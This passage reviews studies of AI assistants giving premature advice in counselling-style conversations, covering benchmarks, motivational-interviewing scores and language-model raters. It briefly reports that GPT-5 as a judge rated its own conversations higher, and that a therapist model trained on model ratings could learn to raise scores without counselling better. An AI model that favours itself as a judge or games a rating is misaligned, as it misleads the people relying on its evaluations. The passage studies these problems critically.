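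The therapists also read six of the conversations, from ChatGPT, Replika and a third chatbot called Pi, without knowing which was which. Many objected that the chatbots gave advice too soon. "There's so little that we know about the person," one said of the family conflict, adding that the couple might have met last week or three years ago. Another compared the directive tone to that of a trainee who wants to help. The same therapist pointed out that in some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so advice to reason with the parents could make a client shut down. Asking about the family first could have prevented such unsuitable advice.

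The therapists wanted less direction in some scenarios, but in the one with suicidal thoughts, they thought the chatbots were too vague and wanted firm instructions and a phone number. A low count of suggestions would have been a bad sign in that scenario.

With only two scenarios, the results may depend heavily on what those scenarios were about. The seven chatbots were of different kinds and were not a random sample from any population, which makes the P values hard to interpret. The therapists also knew their replies were for a study of therapy, whereas the chatbots had no particular reason to treat the messages as a therapy session.

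### The Cognitive Atrophy Bench

The most informative study so far, *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models with an ordinary prompt. It uses "cognitive atrophy" for a pattern in which a model's replies gradually take over the user's coping, interpreting and deciding. The study measured only the replies and did not test whether anyone's thinking had weakened.

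Their benchmark contains 1,576 human counselling conversations from four public collections. Single messages make up 1,212 of them, mostly questions posted to an online counselling site, and the other 364 are transcripts of longer sessions. GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.5 together generated 42,230 replies to these conversations. In the prompt, the researchers told each model only that it was a helpful AI assistant and should read the message carefully and respond. They cut every reply to 300 words.

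Clinically trained reviewers rated 4,100 of the replies in the main analysis (500 to single messages and 3,600 from the longer conversations). They scored ten features of each reply and marked up to five warning flags. The "Fix-It" feature comes closest to measuring premature problem-solving. Reviewers gave 0 for no recommendation, 1 for an inappropriate recommendation and 2 for an appropriate one. Badawi and colleagues then merged the last two, reasoning that good advice takes over a person's problem-solving at least as effectively as bad advice does. The published Fix-It score is therefore the share of replies that contain any recommendation.

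| Model | Fix-It, single messages | Fix-It, longer conversations | Overall index, single messages | Overall index, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 | about 0.56 |

An assistant replying to a first message has no answers to any questions yet, so the Fix-It score for single messages is also the share of conversations in which the first-advice turn is 1 and prior inquiry is 0. All five models nearly always give advice in that first reply. The figure for people in Feng and Magen's experiments was about 70%, although, unlike some people in this benchmark, nobody there had asked for advice.

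In one of the single messages, someone says they think they are too heavy and should exercise and eat better. But they have school, homework and a job at a mall, they can't afford a gym, and their friends won't join them. They don't ask for ideas. The original counsellor only reflected this back, saying that fitting exercise in seemed almost impossible. All five models suggested ways to fit it in, such as short walks, stairs or exercises at home. GPT-5.3 began, "You don't actually need a gym", which is a fairly clear example of the righting reflex. Claude and Gemini reflected before making suggestions and finished with an open question about which small step might be possible.

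This combination seems to have been typical of Claude. Its score for questions implies that at least 82% of its replies to single messages contained a question, and 80% contained a recommendation, so at least 62% must have contained both. Most of Claude's questions therefore came too late to affect the advice. However, when reviewers highlighted the passages that justified their scores, they marked fewer than 0.5 questions per reply on average for every model. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, but reviewers may have left many questions unmarked.

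#### Requests for a fix

The single messages don't clearly show whether the advice was welcome. Someone who writes to a counselling site and expects only one reply has good reason to want a suggestion, and some of the messages end by asking for advice.

The longer conversations provide better evidence about whether assistants had permission to give advice. Reviewers found that clients explicitly sought a solution or tried to hand over a decision in only 4% of turns in one collection and 7% in the other, or about 40 of the 720 turns. Even if all 40 received a recommendation, GPT-5.3 must also have made recommendations in about 75% of its replies to the other turns, and Claude in about 40%. Explicit requests can therefore account for only a small part of the advice. Some of the remaining recommendations may still have had permission, because clients may have agreed to advice in an earlier turn.

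Badawi and colleagues also tested whether replies changed when the user wanted a fix. They correlated requests for a fix with all ten features of the replies for each of the five models, and with single messages, none of the 50 correlations was significant. By contrast, when users wrote about harming themselves or others, all five models were more likely to mention such harm in their replies (correlations from 0.47 to 0.69).

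The lack of adaptation is almost inevitable for GPT-5.3 and Llama, because they made recommendations in 97% of replies and had hardly any room to recommend more when someone asked. The finding is less secure for the other models. The study used only 100 messages, and the weakest correlation to pass the test was 0.27, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also calculated these correlations from the original scores of 0, 1 and 2, on which a higher number can mean better advice rather than more advice.

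#### The drift over ten turns

In the longer conversations, reviewers rated ten turns from each of 72 sessions. Badawi and colleagues report that all five models asked fewer open questions as the conversations went on. The models' scores for closed questions rose by between 0.20 (Claude) and 0.32 (GPT-5.3) from the first turn to the tenth.

The name of this score is confusing. A reply scores 0 if it contains an open question, 0.5 if it contains only closed questions, and 1 if it contains no question. The average would rise by 0.25 if half of the replies switched from open to closed questions, or if a quarter switched from open questions to none. Either change could matter for premature advice, but they would need different corrections.

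There is less evidence that models offered more fixes over time. Badawi and colleagues say in their introduction that all five models became more solution-focused, but in their detailed results, Gemini made more recommendations, Qwen made fewer (a fall of 0.23), and Llama changed little.

The way the researchers generated these conversations is another reason for caution. Each model saw the client's original words and its own earlier replies, but the client had been talking to a human therapist. In one session, a client describes conflicts with their parents and brother, and Claude asks whether these are separate problems or feed into each other. The client's next message can't answer that, because it responds to what the therapist said. A model that keeps asking questions without getting relevant answers might ask fewer of them, and it has no chance to show that it can use an answer. Real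 users might also have steered the conversation differently, by accepting a suggestion or complaining about it.

Over the ten turns, the clients also tended to become less distressed and to ask for fixes less often, perhaps because the human therapists were helping. Asking fewer open questions may be a reasonable response to someone who is calming down.

#### How the index treats replies A and B

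Badawi and colleagues combine their ratings into an index from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. They average the ratings within each of four groups (dependency, empathy, style and safety, and warning flags) and then average the four group scores. The table shows plausible ratings for some replies to the exam user.

| Reply | Dependency | Empathy | Style and safety | Flags | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
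| Reply A: sympathy, then five tips | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Reply A without the last tip, after the user writes "help me pass next time" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Reply B's reflection, then the five tips, then reply B's question | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Reply B: a reflection and an open question | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The index separates reply A from reply B much better than the MITI does. The five models' averages, from 0.48 to 0.61, are much closer to reply A's score. But the second row shows that the index barely accounts for permission. Four study tips for someone who asked for help studying score nearly as badly as five tips for someone who didn't ask.

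The equal weights have some odd consequences. Fix-It is one of four ratings in its group, so it determines only a sixteenth of the index. Listening noises such as "mhm" determine a twelfth, because their group has only three ratings. They count as a risk on the theory that they make users attached to the model. Any mention of suicide or self-harm in a reply also counts as a risk, so an assistant that asks a suicidal user whether they are safe would get a worse score than one that ignores the subject. Badawi and colleagues did not test the index against what later happened to users, so there is no evidence that these weights are better than others. The separate Fix-It scores are easier to interpret.

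#### The reviewers' agreement

The reviewers trained on small shared sets of replies that three experts had also scored. In the second round, six reviewers matched the experts on 78.8% of ratings on average. The researchers dropped a seventh reviewer, who had matched the experts least often.

The rules for counting two ratings as a match were lenient for six of the 20 features. For example, "partially accurate" and "accurate" counted as a match for empathy. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.6% of ratings under these rules and 69.3% under strict matching. The average kappa for the features of the replies was a respectable 0.67, but this version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

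Fix-It was not one of the six lenient features, but Badawi and colleagues give no separate agreement figure for it. It may be more reliable than the average feature, because merging the two higher scores removes what is probably the hardest judgment, whether a recommendation is appropriate. However, most replies in the main analysis had only one reviewer, so one person's habits could affect a score.

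The study's biggest gap is that nobody scored the human counsellors. The benchmark includes their original replies, and counsellors on the question site often gave advice themselves. Without Fix-It scores for those replies, it is impossible to know whether 0.97 is far above normal for such messages or only slightly above it.

### Models with instructions to do motivational interviewing

Jha and colleagues found much more favourable results. They tested ten models on 96 written MI sessions, then tested the best three on the 34 recorded sessions with an addiction psychiatrist. None of the ten showed any MI-non-adherent behaviour on the written sessions. On the recorded sessions, the best three reached the MITI's "good" threshold on all four main scores.

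| Recorded sessions | Psychiatrist | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reflections that were complex | 39% | 96% or more |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8 or more |

Jha and colleagues also ranked the psychiatrist and the models on each session, with a penalty for wordiness. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 of the 34 sessions, and the psychiatrist in 7.

The prompt probably had a lot to do with this, since a model that followed it would be very unlikely to produce reply A. Jha and colleagues tried increasingly detailed versions until the models followed MI closely. In the final version, they described the attitude a counsellor should have, the stages of a session and the main skills. They told the model to draw out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying them, and to leave planning until the client had voiced several. They also warned that ending every reply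 with a question can seem mechanical.

The models also had good examples to follow, because Jha and colleagues always showed them the human therapist's earlier replies instead of their own. In the written sessions, a psychiatrist had edited those replies to follow MI as closely as possible. Each new reply therefore continued a conversation that was already going well, and the models were never tested on conversations that their own bad advice had affected.

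In one recorded session, a client remembers their father drinking spirits straight in the morning. The psychiatrist asks, "No dilution?" Gemini instead writes that the experience "really drew a clear line for you about drinking". Under the MITI, Gemini's reply earns credit as a complex reflection, while the psychiatrist's counts only as a question. Because neither reply offers advice, much of the models' advantage in moments like this does not come from withholding it.

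Earlier studies that Jha and colleagues discuss suggest that the set-up affects scores. Oster and colleagues had GPT-4o hold 45-minute conversations with actors, using a simple prompt. The model averaged 2.5 on the technical score and 2.7 on the relational score, both below the MITI's "fair" thresholds. Like Jha and colleagues, Hu and colleagues kept the client's words fixed and had models rewrite the therapist's. Their ratings were about 4. The models differed as well, so we can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the conversation.

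In *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to find 17 behaviours that help predict how users judge the quality of a motivational interviewing conversation. They then wrote a prompt that made GPT-4 reason step by step with those behaviours in mind. The prompt reduced inappropriate advice by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = −0.258), a small effect. Even so, they report that GPT-4 managed advice better than the human therapists did (d = −0.478), although it remained slightly worse overall.

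This finding may be compatible with that of Chiu and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 gave far more solutions than human therapists. Huang and colleagues counted inappropriate advice, whereas BOLT counts problem-solving of any kind. A model could offer solutions often and still do so less clumsily than a therapist who lectures.

Teferra and colleagues (2026), in *JAMA Network Open*, compared a model's replies with those of therapists. George and Gane (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Venkat Bhat, about the study in *Testing AI Therapy Responses Before They Reach Patients*. The team gave the model an MI conversation up to the point where the therapist would speak and had it write the next reply. One automatic check measured how similar in meaning this reply was to the therapist's, and another measured how well it fitted the conversation and the MI approach. The model's replies often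 fitted but differed from the therapist's. They were also wordier, and got slightly worse in longer conversations. The study is less relevant here than its topic suggests because neither check records whether a reply contains advice. A helpful suggestion made too early might still fit the conversation well.

### Why the results disagree

The clearest explanation is the prompt, because GPT-4's rate of problem-solving nearly halved when Chiu and colleagues changed the prompt but kept the same model. The other studies are fairly consistent with this. Models advised most freely in the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, where the prompt did not mention counselling, and least in the study by Jha and colleagues, where the prompt was a short course in MI. Models given only a brief instruction to act as an MI therapist, like Chiu and colleagues' original prompt, still did a great deal of problem-solving. But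 those were older models, and newer ones may need less explanation.

The studies also compare models with different people. Chiu and colleagues used sessions from public videos, some good and others poor, either deliberately or by accident. Scholich and colleagues used therapists who had time to think and type. Jha and colleagues used one psychiatrist who was speaking to real patients and whose turns were sometimes little more than "okay". The same model can therefore look worse than Scholich's therapists and better than Jha's psychiatrist.

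The next table applies the four coding schemes to the same replies to show what counts as one piece of advice under each. MULTI is the list of therapist techniques that Scholich and colleagues used.

| Reply | BOLT: problem-solving? | MULTI: suggestion? | Fix-It score | MITI non-adherent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Reply A, ending "What do you think of these?" | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
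| Reply A without the last tip, after the user writes "help me pass next time" | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Reply B | no | no | 0 | 0 |

The second and third replies would both add to the alarming rate of advice in three of the studies, but neither would count against the perfect record in the fourth. The user asked for help only before the third reply, and none of the four measures accounts for that difference.

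The models may have given advice even when Jha and colleagues report no non-adherent behaviour. The 100 transcripts they used to test agreement contained 208 instances of persuading with permission. The 15 deliberately directive transcripts probably contributed few of these, since a directive therapist has little reason to ask permission.

None of the studies counted how often an assistant gave advice that was at once early, unrequested and a poor fit. The best estimate for unrequested advice comes from the longer conversations in the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, where it appeared in at least 40% to 75% of replies to clients who had not just asked for a fix, depending on the model. A fairer test would give each model the same messages under a plain prompt and an MI prompt, let users answer the models' questions, and score human counsellors' replies by the same rules.

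It would also have to test the products people use. Badawi and colleagues gave their models a two-sentence prompt, while companies usually give apps such as ChatGPT much longer instructions. One added instruction removed nearly half of GPT-4's problem-solving, so a company's instructions could raise or lower these rates considerably. Newer models may also behave differently, and none of these studies includes one released since the middle of 2026.

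## Can a language model do the rating?

Rating conversations by hand is slow. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that experts spent 80 to 170 hours rating replies to 1,000 short messages. A language model takes about two seconds per utterance (Ali, 2025, *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*). Most recent evaluations therefore use a model rater, a language model that scores conversations in place of a person.

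Model raters label utterances, estimate how real clients rated the alliance, and fill in alliance questionnaires for clients that are also language models. They are good at identifying questions and moderately good at estimating clients' ratings. Nobody has properly tested whether they can identify unrequested advice.

### Labelling utterances

Raw agreement is especially misleading when a label is rare. If a human and a model each mark 10 of the same 100 replies as premature, but only 5 replies are marked by both, their raw agreement is still 90%.

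| | Model: premature | Model: not premature |
|---|---|---|
| Human: premature | 5 | 5 |
| Human: not premature | 5 | 85 |

The model and the human agree on 90 replies out of 100. As in the earlier example of Cohen's kappa, they would agree on about 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is a fairer summary than the 90% agreement because the model missed half of the premature replies. A model that never marked anything would also agree with the human on 90 replies, but its kappa would be 0.

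In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, 2026), two certified facilitators and GPT-4.1 labelled 72 messages from Spanish-language practice sessions. GPT-4.1 found no complex reflections, yet it agreed with the facilitators on about 95% of messages for that label, with a kappa of 0.

Ali's system, AutoMISC, also uses GPT-4.1 but applies the much longer list of labels in the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code. Ali compared its labels with the ones four trained students had agreed on for ten conversations between smokers and a counselling chatbot. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), which describes the chatbot, reports that agreement among the students was 0.68 for the chatbot's utterances, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters.

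| Label | Cardozo: the two humans (kappa) | Cardozo: GPT-4.1 with each human (kappa) | AutoMISC: human labels it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.70 | 0.69, 0.66 | 78 of 79 |
| Closed question | 0.66 | 0.47, 0.53 | 69 of 75 |
| Affirmation | 0.70 | 0.77, 0.66 | 24 of 30 |
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91, 0.91 | 5 of 24 |
| Simple reflection | 0.25 | 0.31, 0.79 | 76 of 134 |
| Complex reflection | 0.55 | 0.00, 0.00 | 21 of 42 |
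| Advice with permission | no such label | no such label | 16 of 42 |
| Advice without permission | no such label | no such label | no examples |

AutoMISC's figures for information and advice are uncertain, because in a coarser tally from the same thesis, the model put more of these utterances in the right group. Overall, AutoMISC matched 68% of the counsellor labels, with a macro-F1 of 0.42. BOLT's classifier had a higher F1 (0.577), but it chose from fewer labels. Ali reports that an earlier system using ten labels from the MITI also had a macro-F1 of 0.42.

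The same model made opposite errors on reflections in the two studies. It missed every complex reflection in Cardozo's sessions, but labelled 39 simple reflections as complex in Ali's. Human raters labelled 24% of the chatbot's reflections as complex, while AutoMISC labelled 44% as complex. The MITI's threshold for a "fair" session is 40%, so replacing the human raters with AutoMISC could plausibly turn a fail into a pass, though the comparison is rough because the MITI and the older code define some labels differently.

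The last row of the table matters most for premature advice. Only two of the chatbot's 580 utterances broke the rules of motivational interviewing, and neither was unrequested advice. Ali then used AutoMISC on 199 conversations with two versions of the chatbot and found that 99% of utterances followed the rules. That figure may well be right, but it relies on a label that the main test did not cover.

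AutoMISC's instructions are also lenient about permission to give advice. A client can give permission just by showing curiosity, and that permission then covers all related advice for several turns unless the topic clearly changes or the client loses interest. If the exam user asked how other people cope with failing, AutoMISC could label a study timetable offered three turns later as permitted.

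Some indirect evidence suggests that the system can recognize poor counselling. Ali ran it on 258 sessions that experts had rated as high or low quality, from the same public collection that Chiu and colleagues used. The share of utterances that followed the rules was enough on its own to classify 87% of sessions correctly, compared with about 60% if every session were labelled high quality. But the low-quality sessions may have had many faults besides unrequested advice.

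A better test would include many bad examples, like the deliberately directive transcripts that Jha and colleagues used to test their human raters. Researchers should also let the model read earlier turns. AutoMISC's macro-F1 for six broad groups of counsellor behaviour rose from 0.54 with no context to 0.80 with three previous turns. Ali thinks the earlier turns help because permission usually comes before the advice.

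### Estimating a real client's rating

A rater that reads transcripts can't question the client, but it may be able to guess how the client would have answered. In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this using 793 text-based counselling sessions in Chinese. The 82 clients and most of the counsellors had filled in the short Working Alliance Inventory after their sessions.

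The scores alone don't show what the client liked or disliked. So for each of the 12 answers in every session, GPT-4o drafted an explanation from the transcript and the client's rating, and a counselling expert corrected it. Li and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the ratings and the 9,516 explanations. They tested it only on clients who weren't in the training data.

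| | Goal | Task | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with clients' ratings: CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correlation: GPT-4o, without special training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Correlation: the counsellors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Mean squared error: CARE | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Mean squared error: GPT-4o | 2.03 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Mean squared error: always guessing the average | about 1.04 | about 1.12 | about 0.86 |

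The correlations are impressive for such a subjective target. Li and colleagues emphasize that CARE did much better than the counsellors, but the comparison favoured CARE, which had learned from hundreds of examples to predict the client's view of the alliance, while the counsellors were reporting their own.

The errors are less impressive. The last row contains the squares of the published standard deviations of the clients' ratings, which approximate the error of a rater that ignores the transcript and always guesses the average. CARE barely improves on this for goals and tasks, and GPT-4o does worse. So CARE can roughly rank sessions, but its score for a single session is typically off by about a point on a five-point scale.

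Even the order of the ratings may be less useful than it seems. The clients contributed almost ten sessions each, and some people give higher ratings than others whatever happens in a session. Part of a model's correlation could therefore come from identifying generous clients. Li and colleagues don't report how well CARE tracks one client's ratings from session to session, which would better indicate whether it can detect that a conversation has gone wrong.

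CARE's mistakes suggest that it relies too heavily on polite words. One client arrived late and left early, but CARE inferred a high level of respect from their courteous language. Another praised earlier sessions but then gave minimal answers, and CARE put too much weight on the praise. Exam users who type "thanks, that's helpful" and close the window could cause the same error.

Even a model that predicted clients' ratings accurately could favour reply A's five tips over reply B's question. In one session, a client gave a low rating for being clearer about how to change. The expert explained that the counsellor had encouraged the client to talk without offering suggestions, and the client had complained, "I still don't know what to do". A model that learns from such ratings will learn, usefully, that clients dislike getting too little advice.

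### Questionnaires for clients who don't exist

CARE at least uses real ratings as its target. Many studies replace the client with a language model too, to produce hundreds of conversations without recruiting anyone.

*MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) generated counselling sessions in which several models jointly wrote the counsellor's lines and another played the client. GPT-4o then filled in the alliance questionnaire from the transcript. On a scale from 1 to 7, MAGneT scored higher than its strongest rival by 0.08 points for tasks, 0.05 for goals and 0.08 for the bond. Only the difference in bond was statistically significant.

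Psychologists saw a much clearer difference. They compared 50 pairs of sessions without knowing which system had produced which, and on average preferred MAGneT's in 77.2% of judgments. An alliance score that hardly differs between sessions experts can tell apart seems a weak way to compare assistants. However, the psychologists weren't rating the alliance, and people can consistently prefer something that is only slightly better.

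When the researchers told simulated clients to be negative, GPT-4o estimated that MAGneT's sessions left these clients with slightly less positive emotion than the rival's did, but psychologists preferred MAGneT's sessions on all nine aspects they considered. Mandal and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was biased against sessions in which the counsellor challenges the client. They may be right, but both judgments could also be correct, because a skilful session can leave someone feeling worse for the moment. Researchers could settle the matter with real clients by asking how they felt, but simulated clients have no feelings to report.

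*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-3.5 both to play the patients and to rate the conversations. The ratings determined which replies a therapist model was trained to prefer. After seven rounds of training, the "working alliance" score rose from 3.39 to 3.78.

That score averages ratings of 17 statements that don't come from the Working Alliance Inventory, such as "The therapist let me know when it was happy or sad". None of them concerns agreement on goals or tasks. One raises the score if the therapist "took charge of the conversation", which is nearly the opposite of what motivational interviewing recommends. Reply A would probably do better on it than reply B.

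The trained model's conversations also averaged 34 turns instead of 44, which Baruch and colleagues interpret as a sign of focus. It could equally mean that the model reached solutions sooner, but nobody coded when it gave advice, so we can't tell. They report that human assessments agreed only moderately with GPT-3.5's ratings, and they acknowledge that a model can learn to get higher ratings without getting better at counselling.

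An alliance questionnaire is worth having only because a client can report information that isn't in the transcript. A simulated client can't do this, because the model playing the exam user has only its instructions and the conversation, so its rating is another assessment of the text.

### MindEval's checks against psychologists

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the digital health company Sword Health, is the most thorough attempt to check both substitutes. A model plays the therapist for 20 turns with each of 50 patients simulated by Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rates every conversation from 1 to 6 on five aspects, including the therapeutic alliance.

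| Model | Average | Alliance | AI-specific communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.83 | 4.03 | 3.11 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.76 | 4.03 | 2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5 | 3.60 | 3.62 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B (lowest of 12) | 2.16 | 2.28 | 1.75 |

All 12 models averaged below 4. They did worst on AI-specific communication, which covers faults such as wordiness and unnatural language. Scores fell further when the conversations ran to 40 turns.

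To check the judge, four psychologists rated conversations between 20 simulated patients and three models. Pombal and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Tau was 0.38 between the judge and the average psychologist, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 for pairs of psychologists. When two models had talked to the same patient, the judge and the average psychologist agreed on which had done better 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

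The judge agreed with psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another. That is a real achievement, but the standard was low because the psychologists often disagreed. The main comparison also averaged all five aspects, so it doesn't show how well the judge rates the alliance itself.

The choice of judge also affects the ratings. With GPT-5 as the judge, the overall ranking of models stayed much the same, but GPT-5's rank improved in 72% of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show this bias towards itself as a judge.

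The simulated patients passed a weaker test, in which researchers measured how closely the models' messages resembled those of ten psychologists pretending to be patients. Detailed instructions made the models' messages more similar to the psychologists'. But psychologists pretending to be patients may not write as real patients do.

The psychologists who rated the conversations noticed that the simulated patients shared very openly and consistently accepted suggestions. This is a serious flaw in a test of premature advice, because early advice does damage when it stops someone from explaining the real problem, or when it doesn't suit them and they resist or leave. A patient who volunteers everything and accepts every suggestion will make a hasty assistant look fine. One psychologist did notice premature advice in the transcripts, complaining that the therapist model "creates all of the solutions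 automatically without eliciting ideas" from the patient.

### What model raters overrate

Badawi and colleagues (2025) tested four model raters on single replies to 1,000 messages about mental health. Nine models and one human had answered each message. The model raters and three experts with psychiatric training scored all the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes.

| Attribute | Average gap between model raters and experts | Consistency of ranking (ICC) |
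|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Helpfulness | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| Understanding | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.36 to 0.87 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 |

The ranges cover the four raters: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They overrated almost everything, especially empathy. If the exaggeration were constant, it would have little effect on comparisons between assistants, but it would affect whether an assistant met a fixed threshold, such as the bond score of 3.45 that chatbot researchers often call high.

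To calculate consistency, Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the messages before checking whether the raters ranked the models similarly. A high figure therefore means that a rater can tell which of the nine models are generally more empathic, but not that it can judge a single reply to the exam user. Some of the figures are also very uncertain because there were only nine models. GPT-4o's consistency for empathy was 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.89.

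The figures for safety and relevance are low partly because the experts gave nearly every model high marks for both, which left little difference between models for the raters to agree about.

Guidance and informativeness had the best results, and Badawi and colleagues consider them suitable for automated ranking. But they define guidance as offering structure, next steps and actionable recommendations, so reply A would score far higher than reply B. Relevance and understanding better reflect whether advice fits the person, but the raters were less consistent on them. A developer who relied on the most dependable scores could end up choosing the assistant that gives the most advice.

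### What a model rater would have to pass

Before researchers use a model's score as an alliance score, they need to compare it with ratings from real people who have just used an assistant. Agreement with experts isn't enough, because the counsellors in Li and colleagues' study predicted their clients' ratings poorly even though they had taken part in the conversations. The test should use people whose data was not used to train the model, and the model's errors should be clearly smaller than those from always guessing the average rating. The model's scores should also track changes in the same person's ratings from one conversation to the next.

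The conversations would need to include premature advice, produced on purpose if necessary. Pairs that differ in one respect would be the most informative. For example, the exam user could get the same four study tips in both conversations but write "help me pass next time" in only one, and ask for nothing in the other. If real users rate the two differently and the model rater doesn't, its score doesn't account for whether the user asked for advice. Researchers would have to repeat the checks for new assistants, and preferably use model raters from several companies, since GPT-5's ratings favoured GPT-5.

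Even a rater that passed would measure users' wellbeing only indirectly. CARE's scores correlate at about 0.5 with clients' ratings, and clients' ratings correlate at about 0.28 with the outcome of therapy. If CARE's scores predict outcomes only through clients' ratings, they would correlate with outcomes at about 0.14, which is about 2% of the variation in outcomes.

A model rater may be more useful for measuring premature advice if it applies simpler labels. AutoMISC recognized almost every question, so a model could probably count how many questions a user answered before the first suggestion. A model's ability to find that first suggestion still needs testing.

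## Do therapy standards apply when the user wants an answer?

Many people who mention a personal problem to an assistant want a quick, practical answer, not counselling. If someone only asked how to word a message, a reply that reflects back what they said and asks an open question may irritate them. A score designed for therapy could rank that reply above a useful one.

### The objection from user intent

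Motivational interviewing assumes that the client has a behaviour to change and the counsellor has time to explore it, but an assistant's user may have one question and five minutes. If the exam user writes "help me pass next time" and gets four sensible study tips, the tips earn no credit on the MITI and score almost as badly as reply A on the Cognitive Atrophy index.

An assistant can also be too gentle. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) describe a scared user who has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks, "What should I do first?" A good reply acknowledges the fear and tells the user to claim unemployment benefit that day, work out their monthly spending, check their health insurance options and start applying for jobs. A poor reply tells them to take time to process the news and reach out to friends. The MITI would barely distinguish between the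 two replies, because suggestions that the user asked for don't affect its summary scores.

Ariel and Laban use a "deletion test", in which raters mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest is still a complete reply. Raters score the damage from 0 to 3, and an average of 2 or more counts as a failure. The researchers wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models. In scenarios that combined distress with a practical obstacle, seven leading models failed 0.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for three small open models.

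So the objection holds for the instruments, but leading models nearly always give practical help to someone who needs it. Training a model to score well on the MITI could change that.

### Fantasia interactions

One reply to the objection is that a request can be a poor guide to what someone needs. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, argue that people often start typing before they have worked out what they want. In what they call a "Fantasia interaction", an assistant "commits to a concrete interpretation" of a request that was only an early sign of the user's intention.

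Jo and colleagues cite studies in which people wrote prompts quickly and revised them after seeing what went wrong. They say people do this because they prefer immediate results to planning, don't realize what else an assistant could do for them, and find some needs hard to put into words. In one of their examples, a user asks for productivity tips when the underlying problem is burnout.

An assistant that answers such a request at once can do harm. The user may have to correct an answer to the wrong question. The answer may produce "false satisfaction", in which the tips bring relief for a day but don't address the burnout. Or the first suggestion may anchor the user's thinking. If the assistant treats the failed exam as a study problem, the user may keep thinking of it that way and put off calling their parents.

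This is a position paper, and most of its evidence comes from people using AI for tasks such as writing and programming, rather than to discuss their troubles. Researchers should also use the idea of false satisfaction carefully, because a critic can always claim that a contented user has some deeper need. Jo and colleagues suggest measures including how often users edit or restart their requests and how closely the final result resembles the assistant's first suggestion. For personal troubles, researchers could also check whether the user comes back a week later with the same problem.

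The argument justifies asking a question or two at the start, but not withholding tips from someone who still wants them after hearing the questions.

### The cost of asking

Asking too many questions can be as unhelpful as asking none. Jo and colleagues tested CollabLLM and Star-Gate, two models that other researchers had trained to handle conversations better. When a test message asked for advice about procrastinating on maths homework, CollabLLM sensibly asked what was making the user lose focus. In another version of the message, the user added that they were a PhD student with clinical depression and a full schedule who had to graduate that semester. CollabLLM responded to that version with reassurance and standard productivity techniques.

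Star-Gate's questions were about which computer science subjects the user found most interesting and, in the longer version, what their favourite hobbies were. Jo and colleagues would have preferred a few questions about the user's energy, whether the assignment was clear and what feelings got in the way, followed by one small first step. They wrote and judged these cases themselves, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Oddly, Star-Gate's questions mentioned computer science even in the version where the user hadn't.

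Star-Gate's approach would score highly on prior inquiry, the number of questions the user answers before the assistant's first suggestion. A better measure would count only questions whose answers could change the advice. A rater could write down two plausible answers to each question and check whether they lead to different suggestions. "Do your parents know about the first attempt?" passes this test, while "What do you do for fun?" probably doesn't. Raters could also count the answers that the assistant never used, such as when a user mentions a tutor and the assistant then recommends finding one.

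Every wasted question also uses up a turn, and since these conversations are often short, some users will leave before they get any help.

### INT-BENCH: timing help for a learner

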